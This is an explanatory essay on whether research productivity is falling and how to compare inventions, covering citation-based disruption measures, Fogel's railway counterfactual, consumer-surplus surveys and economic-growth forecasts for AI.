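How far research productivity has fallen depends a lot on what counts as effort. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, it fell 12-fold for corn and rose for cotton. The effort figure for the whole economy includes money spent on software, music, books and films. Research productivity can also rise before it falls. The years of life saved per 100,000 people associated with each published cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

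Drug research also suffers from what Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on the good ones doctors already prescribe, as if every new song had to beat the Beatles. This has raised the standard for success, though the biology may be no harder than before.

### Is a doubling the right unit?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this definition makes their finding that ideas are getting harder to find almost inevitable. By its count, chip makers had completed 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next one would add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. If that took 25 times as many researchers, each would add over a million times as many transistors as a researcher in the 1970s did.

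Bloom and colleagues accept part of this, saying that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are still the better unit for comparing living standards, since a computer with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as useful. The decline in research productivity also doesn't depend entirely on percentages, because it appears in the medical cases, where output is measured in drugs and years of life.

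A more difficult problem is that researchers may get in one another's way. If two teams make the same discovery, effort doubles but progress doesn't. Suppose effective effort grows only as $S^{3/4}$. The 18-fold rise for chips then counts as

$$18^{3/4} \approx 8.7,$$

so research productivity fell about 9-fold. That is still a large fall, but half of what looked like harder ideas would be crowding.

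### Why chips are a special case

The 18-fold figure makes chips look like a field that is running out of ideas. Bloom and colleagues show that the opposite is closer to the truth. They suppose that research productivity falls as technology improves:

$$\text{research productivity} = \alpha A^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly progress uses up the easy ideas. Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves gives an estimate of 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and 3.4 for the American economy.

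With $\beta = 0.2$, each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by only 13%, because $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$. With $\beta = 3.4$, a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity lowers it by about 90%. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because density doubled so many times, and it could do so because demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for each doubling.

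Each doubling was easier for chip makers than for any other group in the study, so difficulty is a weak excuse for computing's record.

### Comparing Nobel prizes

Growth rates can't be used to compare the importance of individual discoveries, such as relativity and the neutron. In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to do this by giving scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asking which had contributed more to scientific understanding. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces part of Collison and Nielsen's article in The Atlantic. One sample pair was the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. For physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs.

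Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade beat one from another decade. Physics did best from the 1910s to the 1930s and, according to UnHerd, had another good period in the 1960s before declining. The first decade of prizes did badly, partly because the committee had once rewarded a better way of lighting lighthouses. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century did better than the first but showed no clear trend.

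New Things Under the Sun points out that even a flat trend suggests discoveries were getting harder. The number of scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the prize committees had more work to choose from, and the winners should have got better. But each field has only one prize a year, which at most three people can share. If the number of excellent discoveries had tripled, most of the extra ones would not have won a prize, so the survey would have missed them.

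The survey also favours older work, which has had longer to prove important. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, so by 2018 physicists had seen 86 years of its consequences, including nuclear power. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for 1960s work on the atmosphere, because climate scientists had since built so much on it. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* puts the average wait for a prize at about 20 years.

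Collison and Nielsen tried to limit this bias by stopping at the end of the 1980s. They said only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a physics prize, too few to judge. That count looks too low. By 2018 the committee had honoured at least five, which is still not many: a new state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), evidence that neutrinos have mass (1998), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015).

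The committees may be working through a backlog. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind each year's science prizes were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 only about half were. But the committees can still act quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less than a decade after their main discoveries. The low scores of the 1970s and 1980s could still improve. A lack of time is much less likely to explain the gap between the 1920s and the 1950s, since physicists had had at least sixty years to assess the work of both decades.

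### The disruption index

Prizes cover a tiny share of research. In a 2023 Nature study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded that both had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on.

They measured this with the CD index, which uses the papers that appear in the five years after a given paper. Let $N_F$ be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

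$$CD_5 = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

Suppose a paper refers to two earlier works. Over the next five years, six papers cite it alone, two cite it together with one of the earlier works, and two cite only the earlier works. Its score is

$$\frac{6-2}{6+2+2} = 0.4.$$

A score of 1 means that everyone who used the paper ignored its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone cited both.

Now suppose the database has lost the paper's list of references. No later paper can then share a reference with it, so all eight papers that cite it count towards $N_F$. The score becomes 8/8, or 1, and the missing data makes a fairly ordinary paper look revolutionary.

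Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that references missing from the databases had produced much of the measured decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the original study's charts, though not from its averages. Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 randomly chosen papers and 100 randomly chosen patents that had this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors became rarer as databases improved, which would lower the average score over time even if science hadn't changed. Without the hidden entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

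Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database. For papers, Holst and colleagues had relied largely on SciSciNet, a free source. Park and colleagues matched its entries to other records and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which nobody would expect to cite earlier research. The critics had also checked 100 papers by hand. The Web of Science, the database behind the original result, included 48 of these and had recorded references for 45 of the 48.

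Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts separately for works with no references. The average score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this is about the difference between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. That makes the decline look large, but the difference is small on a scale from −1 to 1, so the index is poor at picking out great discoveries.

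Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that the errors "can partially drive" the decline (VUB, 2026). The Economist reports that the two sides still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the original data properly, and calls the question moot. INSEAD, Park's business school, counts more than 100 independent studies that find a decline, some of them without using citation data.

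Disruption scores also fall as reference lists get longer, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) show in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. A paper that cites fifty works instead of two gives later authors many more chances to cite one of those works too, which raises $N_B$ and $N_R$. After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a further critique by Jens Newig and colleagues, who argue that in the social sciences a high score more often comes from relabelled ideas or missing citations than from a breakthrough.

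Some decline in the average probably remains after the data errors are corrected, but its size is uncertain. The number of disruptive papers can still rise when the average falls. If their share halves while the total number of papers grows tenfold, scientists publish five times as many disruptive papers as before. The index can also give a paper a high score simply because it lacks references. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it would score 1 as soon as anyone cited it, even though Lorentz and Poincaré had already worked out most of the mathematics.

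### When is it fair to adjust for difficulty?

It is fair to adjust for difficulty when judging how well researchers are doing. Keeping chip density growing at 35% a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, but that does not mean an engineer in 2014 was doing a worse job.

But adjusting for difficulty requires evidence other than the results themselves. Research productivity would also fall if scientists became less able, spent more time on paperwork, or worked on protecting their employers' market position. If we take the fall as proof that problems got harder, and then credit researchers for facing harder problems, we can excuse any performance.

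Sometimes there is independent evidence that discoveries have become harder to make. Michelson and Morley's 1887 apparatus fitted on a stone slab about 1.5 metres across. The LIGO detectors, which used the same principle to find gravitational waves, have arms 4 km long because the waves change the length of those arms by less than the width of a proton. Michelson could not have detected such waves with his apparatus, however clever he was. A fair adjustment for difficulty must also count what has become easier. Einstein spent years on mathematics that a physicist can now look up, and he had no computer to check it.

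How much people benefit from a discovery doesn't depend on how hard it was to make. A patient is no healthier because a drug took longer to find. Chlorinating a city's water was much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open from 1859 until November 2026, but it saved far more lives. Gordon and Cowen are mainly concerned with living standards, so harder problems may explain the slowdown they describe, but they don't make it any smaller.

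### When AI does the research

For AI, difficulty is also a poor guide to merit, because what is hard for people, such as reading ten thousand papers, may be easy for a machine. A person needs decades to absorb a field, and that knowledge is lost when they die. Developers can train a model once and run thousands of copies, so the burden of knowledge may matter much less.

The more important change is that research effort could become cheap and plentiful. Bloom and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of what that would do. Suppose AI raises research effort across the American economy tenfold at once, and effort then stays at the new level. Total factor productivity had been growing at about 1.5% a year, so it would start growing at 15%. As the easier ideas ran out, growth would slow. Starting from $A = 1$ with growth rate $g_0$, the equation gives

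$$A(t) = (1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 3.4$ and $g_0 = 0.15$, growth would fall back to 1.5% after about 18 years, by which time productivity would have nearly doubled. With the old level of research effort, it would have risen by about 21%. At Gordon's rate for 1920–1970, productivity took 37 years to double. Ten times the research would therefore produce roughly the same gains as the best part of the twentieth century in half the time, but the faster growth would then end unless research effort kept increasing.

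In a field like chips, where $\beta$ is 0.2, the same tenfold rise would last until the technology was

$$10^{1/0.2} = 100{,}000$$

times better. The effect of AI on research therefore depends heavily on whether it is applied to fields with plenty of ideas left. It also depends on whether AI can open new ones, which would change $\beta$ itself. Park and colleagues mention several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young fields, AI among them.

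The calculation treats an AI researcher as a full substitute for a human one, which overstates what AI can do in most sciences. A model can suggest a thousand cancer drugs in an afternoon, but doctors still have to give them to patients and wait to see whether they work. Mathematics has no such delay, which is one reason to expect AI to produce research results there first.

AI will also make the old measure of research productivity harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on AI that does the work of 100 people, and a researcher costs $100,000 a year. Bloom and colleagues' method would count that spending as ten researchers. If the laboratory made ten times as much progress as ten people would have, its measured research productivity would rise tenfold, even though ideas were just as hard to find as before.

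## Which kinds of technical progress matter most?

Economists and historians have tried several ways of ranking inventions, and the results often disagree because the methods measure different things. Electrification comes near the top of almost any ranking of modern technologies, but the positions of relativity, flight, the smartphone and language models vary widely depending on whether one cares most about science, income or daily life.

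### Lists of milestones

The simplest method is to list important events and see how closely they follow one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He took milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plotted the time from each one to the next against how long ago it happened, using logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence that progress has been accelerating for billions of years.

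A compiler who remembers recent events in more detail would get the same line. Suppose a list has one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points lie on a straight line. Someone who made such a list in 1900 would have found progress accelerating towards 1900. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists to reduce the effect of any one person's taste, but the lists were all compiled at roughly the same time, so they probably share this bias.

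Counting innovations can also suggest that progress has slowed. The figure Cowen used, in which innovation per person peaks in 1873, comes from *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005). Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from one history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. He projected that by 2024 the rate would fall below the Dark Ages' peak of three events a year per billion people.

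With about eight billion people, that is still roughly 24 important events a year, and everyone can benefit from all of them. Yamamura's objection to dividing by population applies here, because a vaccine doesn't protect each person less when there are more people.

Huebner admitted that the choice of events was subjective. The list had 37 entries for space shuttle missions, and he argued that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. But the list ran to 2003 and came from a book published in 2004, so its compilers had little time to learn which recent inventions mattered.

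Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, stopped their count at 1999 for this reason. They used language models to pick out 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia, and found that American innovations per person had risen steadily for two centuries. Huebner, by contrast, had found that American patents per person peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the patent rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to three quarters of its peak by 1999. Two reasonable counts for the same country therefore differ even in the direction of change.

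Some lists do agree. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.853 between one index of innovation and another based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. But historians read one another's books and tend to include the same famous events, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. We also can't learn from any count whether the telephone mattered more than the 30th shuttle mission.

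### Breakthrough patents

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to weigh inventions instead of only counting them. They compared the words in each American patent with those in earlier and later patents. An important patent should be unlike what came before it and similar to what came after. Their score is, in essence,

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{similarity to later patents}}{\text{similarity to earlier patents}}.$$

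Suppose a patent's similarity to patents from the previous few years adds up to 2, and its similarity to those from the next few years adds up to 10. Its score is 10 divided by 2, or 5. A patent in a crowded field might have totals of 20 and 22 and score only 1.1, even though its total for later patents is higher.

This measure doesn't rely on citations, which the US patent office didn't record consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association. The high-scoring patents look sensible. *Which revolution is more historic*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, lists the telephone (1876), the light bulb (1880), the alternating-current motor (1888) and the Wrights' aeroplane (1906). Kelly and colleagues find three waves of such patents. The first came in the 1880s, mainly in electricity and transport, the second between the world wars, mainly in chemicals and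 electricity, and the third since the 1980s, in computing and communications. By this measure, computing ranks with the earlier great waves.

But the method measures an invention's influence on other patents, not on people. A technology that leads to thousands of patents for slightly different phone cases could score well. Relativity has no score, since nobody can patent a law of nature, and the most recent inventions can't have one yet.

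### Fogel's railways

A better question is how much worse off people would have been with the next-best alternative, which the economic historian Robert Fogel asked about railways in the 1960s. Most historians thought that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without them, with freight moving by river, canal and wagon. Anyone who claims that an invention mattered is already making a claim about a world without it, but according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, traditional historians thought Fogel's approach was close to science fiction.

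Fogel called the extra cost of moving the same freight by other means the "social saving" of the railways:

$$\text{social saving} = (p_{\text{alternative}} - p_{\text{rail}}) \times Q_{\text{rail}},$$

where $p$ is the price of moving a ton and $Q_{\text{rail}}$ is the amount the railways carried. He judged that farming would pay only within about forty miles of navigable water, because wagons were so expensive. According to National Review, 76% of the farmland of the time lay within that distance of the canals and rivers. Fogel concluded that the railways had added at most 5% to national output in 1890, a figure given in the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*. If income per person grows 2% a year, that is about two and a half years' growth.

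The formula overstates one part of the benefit. Suppose railways carry 100 million tons at $2 a ton, and boats would charge $3. The social saving is $100 million. But at $3, farmers might send only 60 million tons. If demand falls in a straight line between the two prices, the loss to customers is

$$\$1 \times \frac{100 + 60}{2}\ \text{million} = \$80\ \text{million}.$$

That second figure is the consumer surplus, which Tim Leunig, an economic historian, considers the best definition of a new technology's value to welfare.

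The formula also leaves out a benefit that may be far larger. Suppose a flour mill sells flour for $10 a barrel and produces it for $7, but can't expand because it lacks capital or has too few customers within reach. Each extra barrel would add $3 of value beyond its cost. A railway that brings the mill new customers creates this gain as well as saving on freight. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg included such effects and estimated that American output in 1890 would have been 25% lower without the expanded rail network, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Earlier estimates put the loss at about 3%. At 2% growth a year, making up a 25% loss would take about fourteen years.

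The larger estimate depends on how badly the economy of 1890 was using its labour and capital, which is hard to measure. Economists still disagree about the value of railways by a factor of eight more than a century later, so we shouldn't expect a precise figure for AI. Fogel's question is still useful, because the value of a chatbot is how much better it is than the alternative, which is often a search engine or a colleague.

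### What people would accept to go without

Economists can also ask people directly how much money they would accept to give up a product. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each participating American Facebook user a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to give it up for a month. To encourage serious answers, they acted on the choices of one respondent in 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. In 2016 the median user needed about $48 to agree.

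In 2026 Brynjolfsson and Collis applied the method to chatbots, this time without real payments. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They fitted the equation

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}},$$

where $p$ is the offer and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants they estimated from the answers. Half of users accept when the exponent is zero, so the median value is $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, which came to about $11. The mean was $124.50, because a minority value the tools very highly, and 12% refused even $500. Multiplying the mean by 115.3 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. By July 2026 this had risen to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What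 is generative AI worth?*, but only because there were more users. The average user valued the tools slightly less than in March.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. In the 2019 study, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers used a second method, in which people picked the best and worst of several losses, such as a year without email or a year with $500 less pay. The table compares the two methods.

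| Loss for one year | Median answer to a direct offer | Place in the ranking of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Email | $8,414 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | Between $10 and $100 |
| Online shopping | $842 | Between $100 and $500 |
| Smartphone | Not asked | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Air travel | Not asked | Between $5 and $10 |
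| Toilets at home | Not asked | Above $20,000 |

The methods rank goods similarly, with a correlation of 0.911, but for maps the amounts differ at least 36-fold. The experiments are more useful for ranking goods than for pricing them. Even the rankings can be strange. People placed a year without air travel just below a year without breakfast cereal, probably because many of them would not have flown that year anyway.

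A deeper problem is that people answer assuming everyone else keeps the product. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied TikTok and Instagram among college students. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the results for TikTok. Students wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok alone for four weeks. But users would have paid an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, and the average was $43 when it included students who didn't use it. When asked why they used something they wished would disappear, users most often said they were afraid of missing out.

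Willingness-to-accept experiments tend to overrate social media and underrate sanitation. A household that installs a toilet and connects it to a sewer also protects its neighbours from disease, but people don't include that benefit in the price they would accept to give up their own toilet.

### The toilet or the iPhone

Gordon invented the best-known test of this kind, a choice between two options in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012). Option A is to keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that can reach Amazon, but nothing invented since. Option B is to have everything up to Facebook and the iPad, but to carry water in and waste out, and to walk to an outhouse even at 3 a.m. in the rain. His audiences laughed because A was so obviously better. In his 2013 TED talk, he updated option B to include the iPhone, according to *Are the best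 years of economic growth behind us* (Bangor Daily News, 2015).

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected in *The Post-Productive Economy*, published on The Technium, that hundreds of millions of people had already chosen B. He had stayed with farmers in Yunnan, China, who lived in large, finely carved houses and had mobile phones but no running water or even an outhouse. Gordon replied that a phone is cheap, whereas a flush toilet is useless without pipes and sewers that no household can build alone. He added that people who choose A can keep ordinary mobile phones, which existed in 2002. Gordon was right on both points, because what a family buys depends on price as well as value, and the farmers weren't choosing between A and B.

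But the test compares the total value of running water with the value of what one decade added, so it doesn't support a claim about the pace of progress. An American with indoor plumbing in 1912, asked to give up either running water or everything invented since 1902, would surely have kept the water. Yet that decade produced the aeroplane, modern air conditioning, the first fully synthetic plastic and the Model T Ford. Gordon considers those years part of the fastest century in history, and they would fail his test too, so failing it can't be a sign of slow progress.

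To compare rates, we need the value that each technology added in a period. A rough version is

$$V = \sum_i v_i \,\Delta s_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the yearly value of technology $i$ to someone who has it, and $\Delta s_i$ is the increase in the share of people who have it. Indoor toilets spread to a little over 80% of American city homes between about 1890 and 1940, or 16 percentage points a decade. At $20,000 a year, they added 0.16 × 20,000 = $3,200 per home per decade. Smartphones reached about 80% of American adults in roughly twelve years, or 67 points a decade. At $750, they added about $500 per adult per decade.

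The toilet still comes out ahead, but by about 6 to 1 instead of 27 to 1, because smartphones spread much faster. These figures use today's valuations, and the toilet's is a minimum, so the true gap may be larger. A proper test would also add up everything else that spread in each period. Avinash Collis, one of the economists behind the choice experiments, has estimated that improvements to smartphones, such as better cameras, added 0.63 percentage points a year to a measure of American growth that includes consumer benefits. That is substantial, but smaller than the one-percentage-point fall in labour productivity growth that Gordon reports, from 2.3% a year in 1891–1972 to 1.3% in 2004–2012. The earlier period would also need a similar correction for cars and radios.

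### Biases in judging inventions

Comparing the best of a century with an ordinary recent year makes the present look worse than it is. Suppose the pace of invention never changed, and each year's best invention was equally likely to be the greatest of all. The chance that one particular recent year would beat the best of the previous hundred is only 1 in 101, or about 1%. A whole recent decade would win with a probability of

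$$\frac{10}{10 + 100} \approx 9\%.$$

People would therefore complain about decline in about ten decades out of eleven, even though nothing had declined.

Forgetting past failures makes this worse. Edison is famous for the light bulb, but few people remember that he also promoted concrete houses and concrete furniture. Gordon recalls that in the late 1940s people expected every family to own a vertical take-off aircraft within a generation. We compare the successes we remember from the past with everything now on sale, including apps that will be forgotten by 2050.

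Hindsight has a similar effect, because we credit old inventions with later engineers' improvements. We now see the Wrights' 1903 aircraft as the ancestor of the jumbo jet, but a fair judge in 1907 would have seen a dangerous machine with almost no uses.

Familiarity can make people undervalue old technology or overvalue it. People stop noticing benefits they have always had. Gordon's talk counteracted this by reminding the audience of Hurricane Sandy, which had left many people without basic services a few months before. But people also build their lives around old technologies. An American suburb is almost unlivable without a car, partly because planners designed it for cars. Its residents would demand a huge sum to give up driving, and part of that sum would reflect the suburb's layout rather than the benefit cars originally brought.

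### Five advances compared

The table ranks five advances by five criteria, where 1 is the highest. The ranks are illustrative, since several are judgments on which reasonable people could differ.

| Advance | Scientific depth | Breadth of use | Measured output | Welfare | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Electrification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Flight | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
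| Smartphone | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Language models | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Relativity clearly ranks first for scientific depth, because it changed what physicists mean by time, space and gravity. Electrification is second, as it applied one of the great discoveries of the nineteenth century. Language models are third and the airplane fourth, though they could easily swap places. Researchers have found some regularities in how language models improve with more computation, but they have little explanation for them. The Wrights corrected the figures in an existing formula for lift. The smartphone is fifth, because it mostly combined parts that already existed.

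Electrification is by far the most widely used of these advances, and more people use smartphones than language models. Relativity ranks last by direct use, but counting indirect use would move it near the top, because every phone that uses satellite navigation relies on clocks that engineers have corrected for relativity. It gets much less credit under Fogel's question of what would have happened without it, since engineers would probably have noticed the clocks drifting by the same amount every day and adjusted them.

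The order changes again when the five are ranked by measured output, although no common measure covers them all. Flight moves up to second because it supports large industries and has had a century to do so. Smartphones spread while productivity was growing slowly, and Federal Reserve staff judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far.

Electricity probably matters most for welfare. The 2019 experiment didn't ask people to value it, but losing it would also mean losing the internet, which people ranked above $1,000 a year. Smartphones come next. The median user's value for chatbots is $11 a month, or about $137 a year, compared with $5 to $10 a year for air travel. It's unclear which of those two really ranks higher, because the chatbot figure covers only people who use chatbots and comes from a direct offer, the method that gave much higher answers in 2019.

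Language models have spread faster than smartphones, electricity or air travel did. About half of American adults were using generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, and about half had smartphones within six years of the first iPhone. Electricity took about forty years to reach half of American homes. About half of American adults had flown by the early 1970s, nearly seventy years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

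Averaging the five ranks would put relativity last, which is absurd if one cares about science. Suppose instead that scientific depth gets a weight of $w$ and the other four criteria share the rest equally. Relativity's average rank is then $w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 4w$, while the smartphone's is $5w + 2.25(1-w) = 2.25 + 2.75w$. Relativity comes out ahead if

$$5 - 4w < 2.25 + 2.75w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.41.$$

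To rank above electrification, it needs a weight of about 0.78. People who argue about whether a phone matters more than relativity may agree on all the facts and disagree only about the weight $w$.

Some rankings hold however one weighs the criteria, though. Electrification, for example, beats flight on all five. It loses to the smartphone only on speed of adoption, so anyone who thinks the smartphone is the greater achievement has to either care about speed more than almost anything else or dispute the ranks.

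### Diane Coyle on human needs

Diane Coyle (2026), an economist at Cambridge, thinks people should judge a technology by the needs it meets rather than by what it can do. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, she imagines a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 who sees a printing press and predicts that printing will become the main source of economic growth. Printing changed Europe profoundly, but it is now only 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation is about 2%. Coyle calls such technologies both fundamental, because the economy couldn't exist without them, and unimportant, because they no longer drive growth.

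The shares are small partly because the technologies succeeded. If the price of light falls to a tenth and people use five times as much, they spend half as much on it. A technology's share of GDP is therefore a bad measure of its importance. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink too as machine thinking becomes cheap, while people pay relatively more for trust, human relationships and handmade things. She calls economic value "a moral metric, not a technical one", and argues that growth will then depend on whether AI helps to solve problems that people still have.

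Her argument is a good corrective to judging AI by benchmark scores. A model that doubles its score on a mathematics test has met no one's needs until somebody uses the result. Her argument also explains why chlorinated water ranks so far above many cleverer inventions. But needs are harder to identify than she suggests. Nobody in 1870 felt a need for a telephone, and students use TikTok while wishing it didn't exist. Markets also give more weight to the wants of rich people than to those of poor people, so deciding whose needs matter takes a moral judgment that no economic measure can supply.

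### Knowledge for its own sake

A strict test of needs would also rank most of fundamental physics near the bottom. One defence is that knowledge with no apparent use often turns out to be useful. In a 1939 essay, the American educator Abraham Flexner argued that Maxwell and Hertz, who had not been looking for anything practical, deserved more credit for radio than Guglielmo Marconi, who made it a business. This is a good reason to pay for research, but it justifies knowledge only by its practical results, and much knowledge never produces any.

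The other defence is that understanding the world is valuable in itself. In 1969 a senator asked the physicist Robert Wilson whether a proposed particle accelerator would help defend the country. Wilson answered that it would not, except by helping make the country worth defending. Many people value art in the same way. If two societies were equally healthy and rich, but only one knew that the universe was expanding, most of us would think that one better off.

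A government can't work out from this how many hospitals to give up for a particle accelerator, but economists face the same difficulty in valuing wilderness. They have surveyed people on what they would pay to preserve places they will never visit, and could ask similar questions about discoveries.

If knowledge matters because it helps people understand something, a result is less valuable when nobody understands it. In November 2026 a computer check confirmed that the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Until mathematicians can explain why the proof works, they know that the hypothesis is true but have less of the understanding they wanted from proving it.

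## Can the twentieth century be used to forecast AI?

History is a useful guide to how quickly AI will change the economy, but a poor one to what AI will be able to do. Some of the disagreement about AI's future comes from people using evidence about AI's capabilities to forecast the speed of economic change, or vice versa.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. An engineer estimating how long a bridge will take to build can look up similar bridges. AI has no obvious reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on which one people choose.

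### Three reference classes

If AI is a software product like the web browser, firms will adopt it over many years and economic growth will hardly change. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an impact about the size of the internet's would be hard to see in national statistics.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, the precedents are electricity and computers. American labour productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the electric age and about one and a half points faster in the computer boom. Forecasts from 2023 were in this range or somewhat above it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 extra points a year and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's forecast of 2.8.

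AI might also be a new source of research labour, in which case the relevant history is much longer than one century. *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts world economic growth at 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, and 2.8% in the twentieth century. One explanation for the acceleration is that more people had more ideas, and better technology then fed more people. That loop broke around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since then, with no sign of speeding up. But AI could restart the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into more computers. Open Philanthropy considers growth above 30% a year plausible this century.

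Even this class doesn't give a single base rate. Growth rose from 0.1% to 2.8% a year, an increase of 28-fold or 2.7 percentage points. Another 28-fold increase would take growth to 78%, while another 2.7-point increase would take it to only 5.5%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show how much a forecast can depend on the reference class. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity. When they fit the model to American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they fit it to the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which can't literally happen but means that growth explodes.

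Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist ten years ago would have known its basic parts. The objection is fair, because the two forecasts differ in which industry they use as a guide, and we can't use the model to determine which industry AI will resemble. RAND finds a similar gap between forecasts with another model, in which treating AI systems as independent agents instead of tools adds 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth.

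### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI should be treated as research labour, and that it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would start soon after AI matches human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades and could happen much sooner.

They begin with the supply of AI researchers. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run

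$$10 \times 2.5 = 25$$

times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times as fast, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%. Doubling times give a less dramatic ratio. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years, which makes AI roughly 80 times as fast. By either measure, AI would do most of the world's research soon after drawing level with people.

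They then work out how much research a century of progress requires. Their equation extends the one that Bloom and colleagues used to measure falling research productivity:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{3/4} A^{-2.4}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology and $S$ is research effort. The exponent 3/4 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. If effort grows 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which they take as the normal pace. To go ten times as fast, effort has to jump 21.5-fold at the start (because $21.5^{3/4} \approx 10$) and then grow 40% a year:

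$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620.$$
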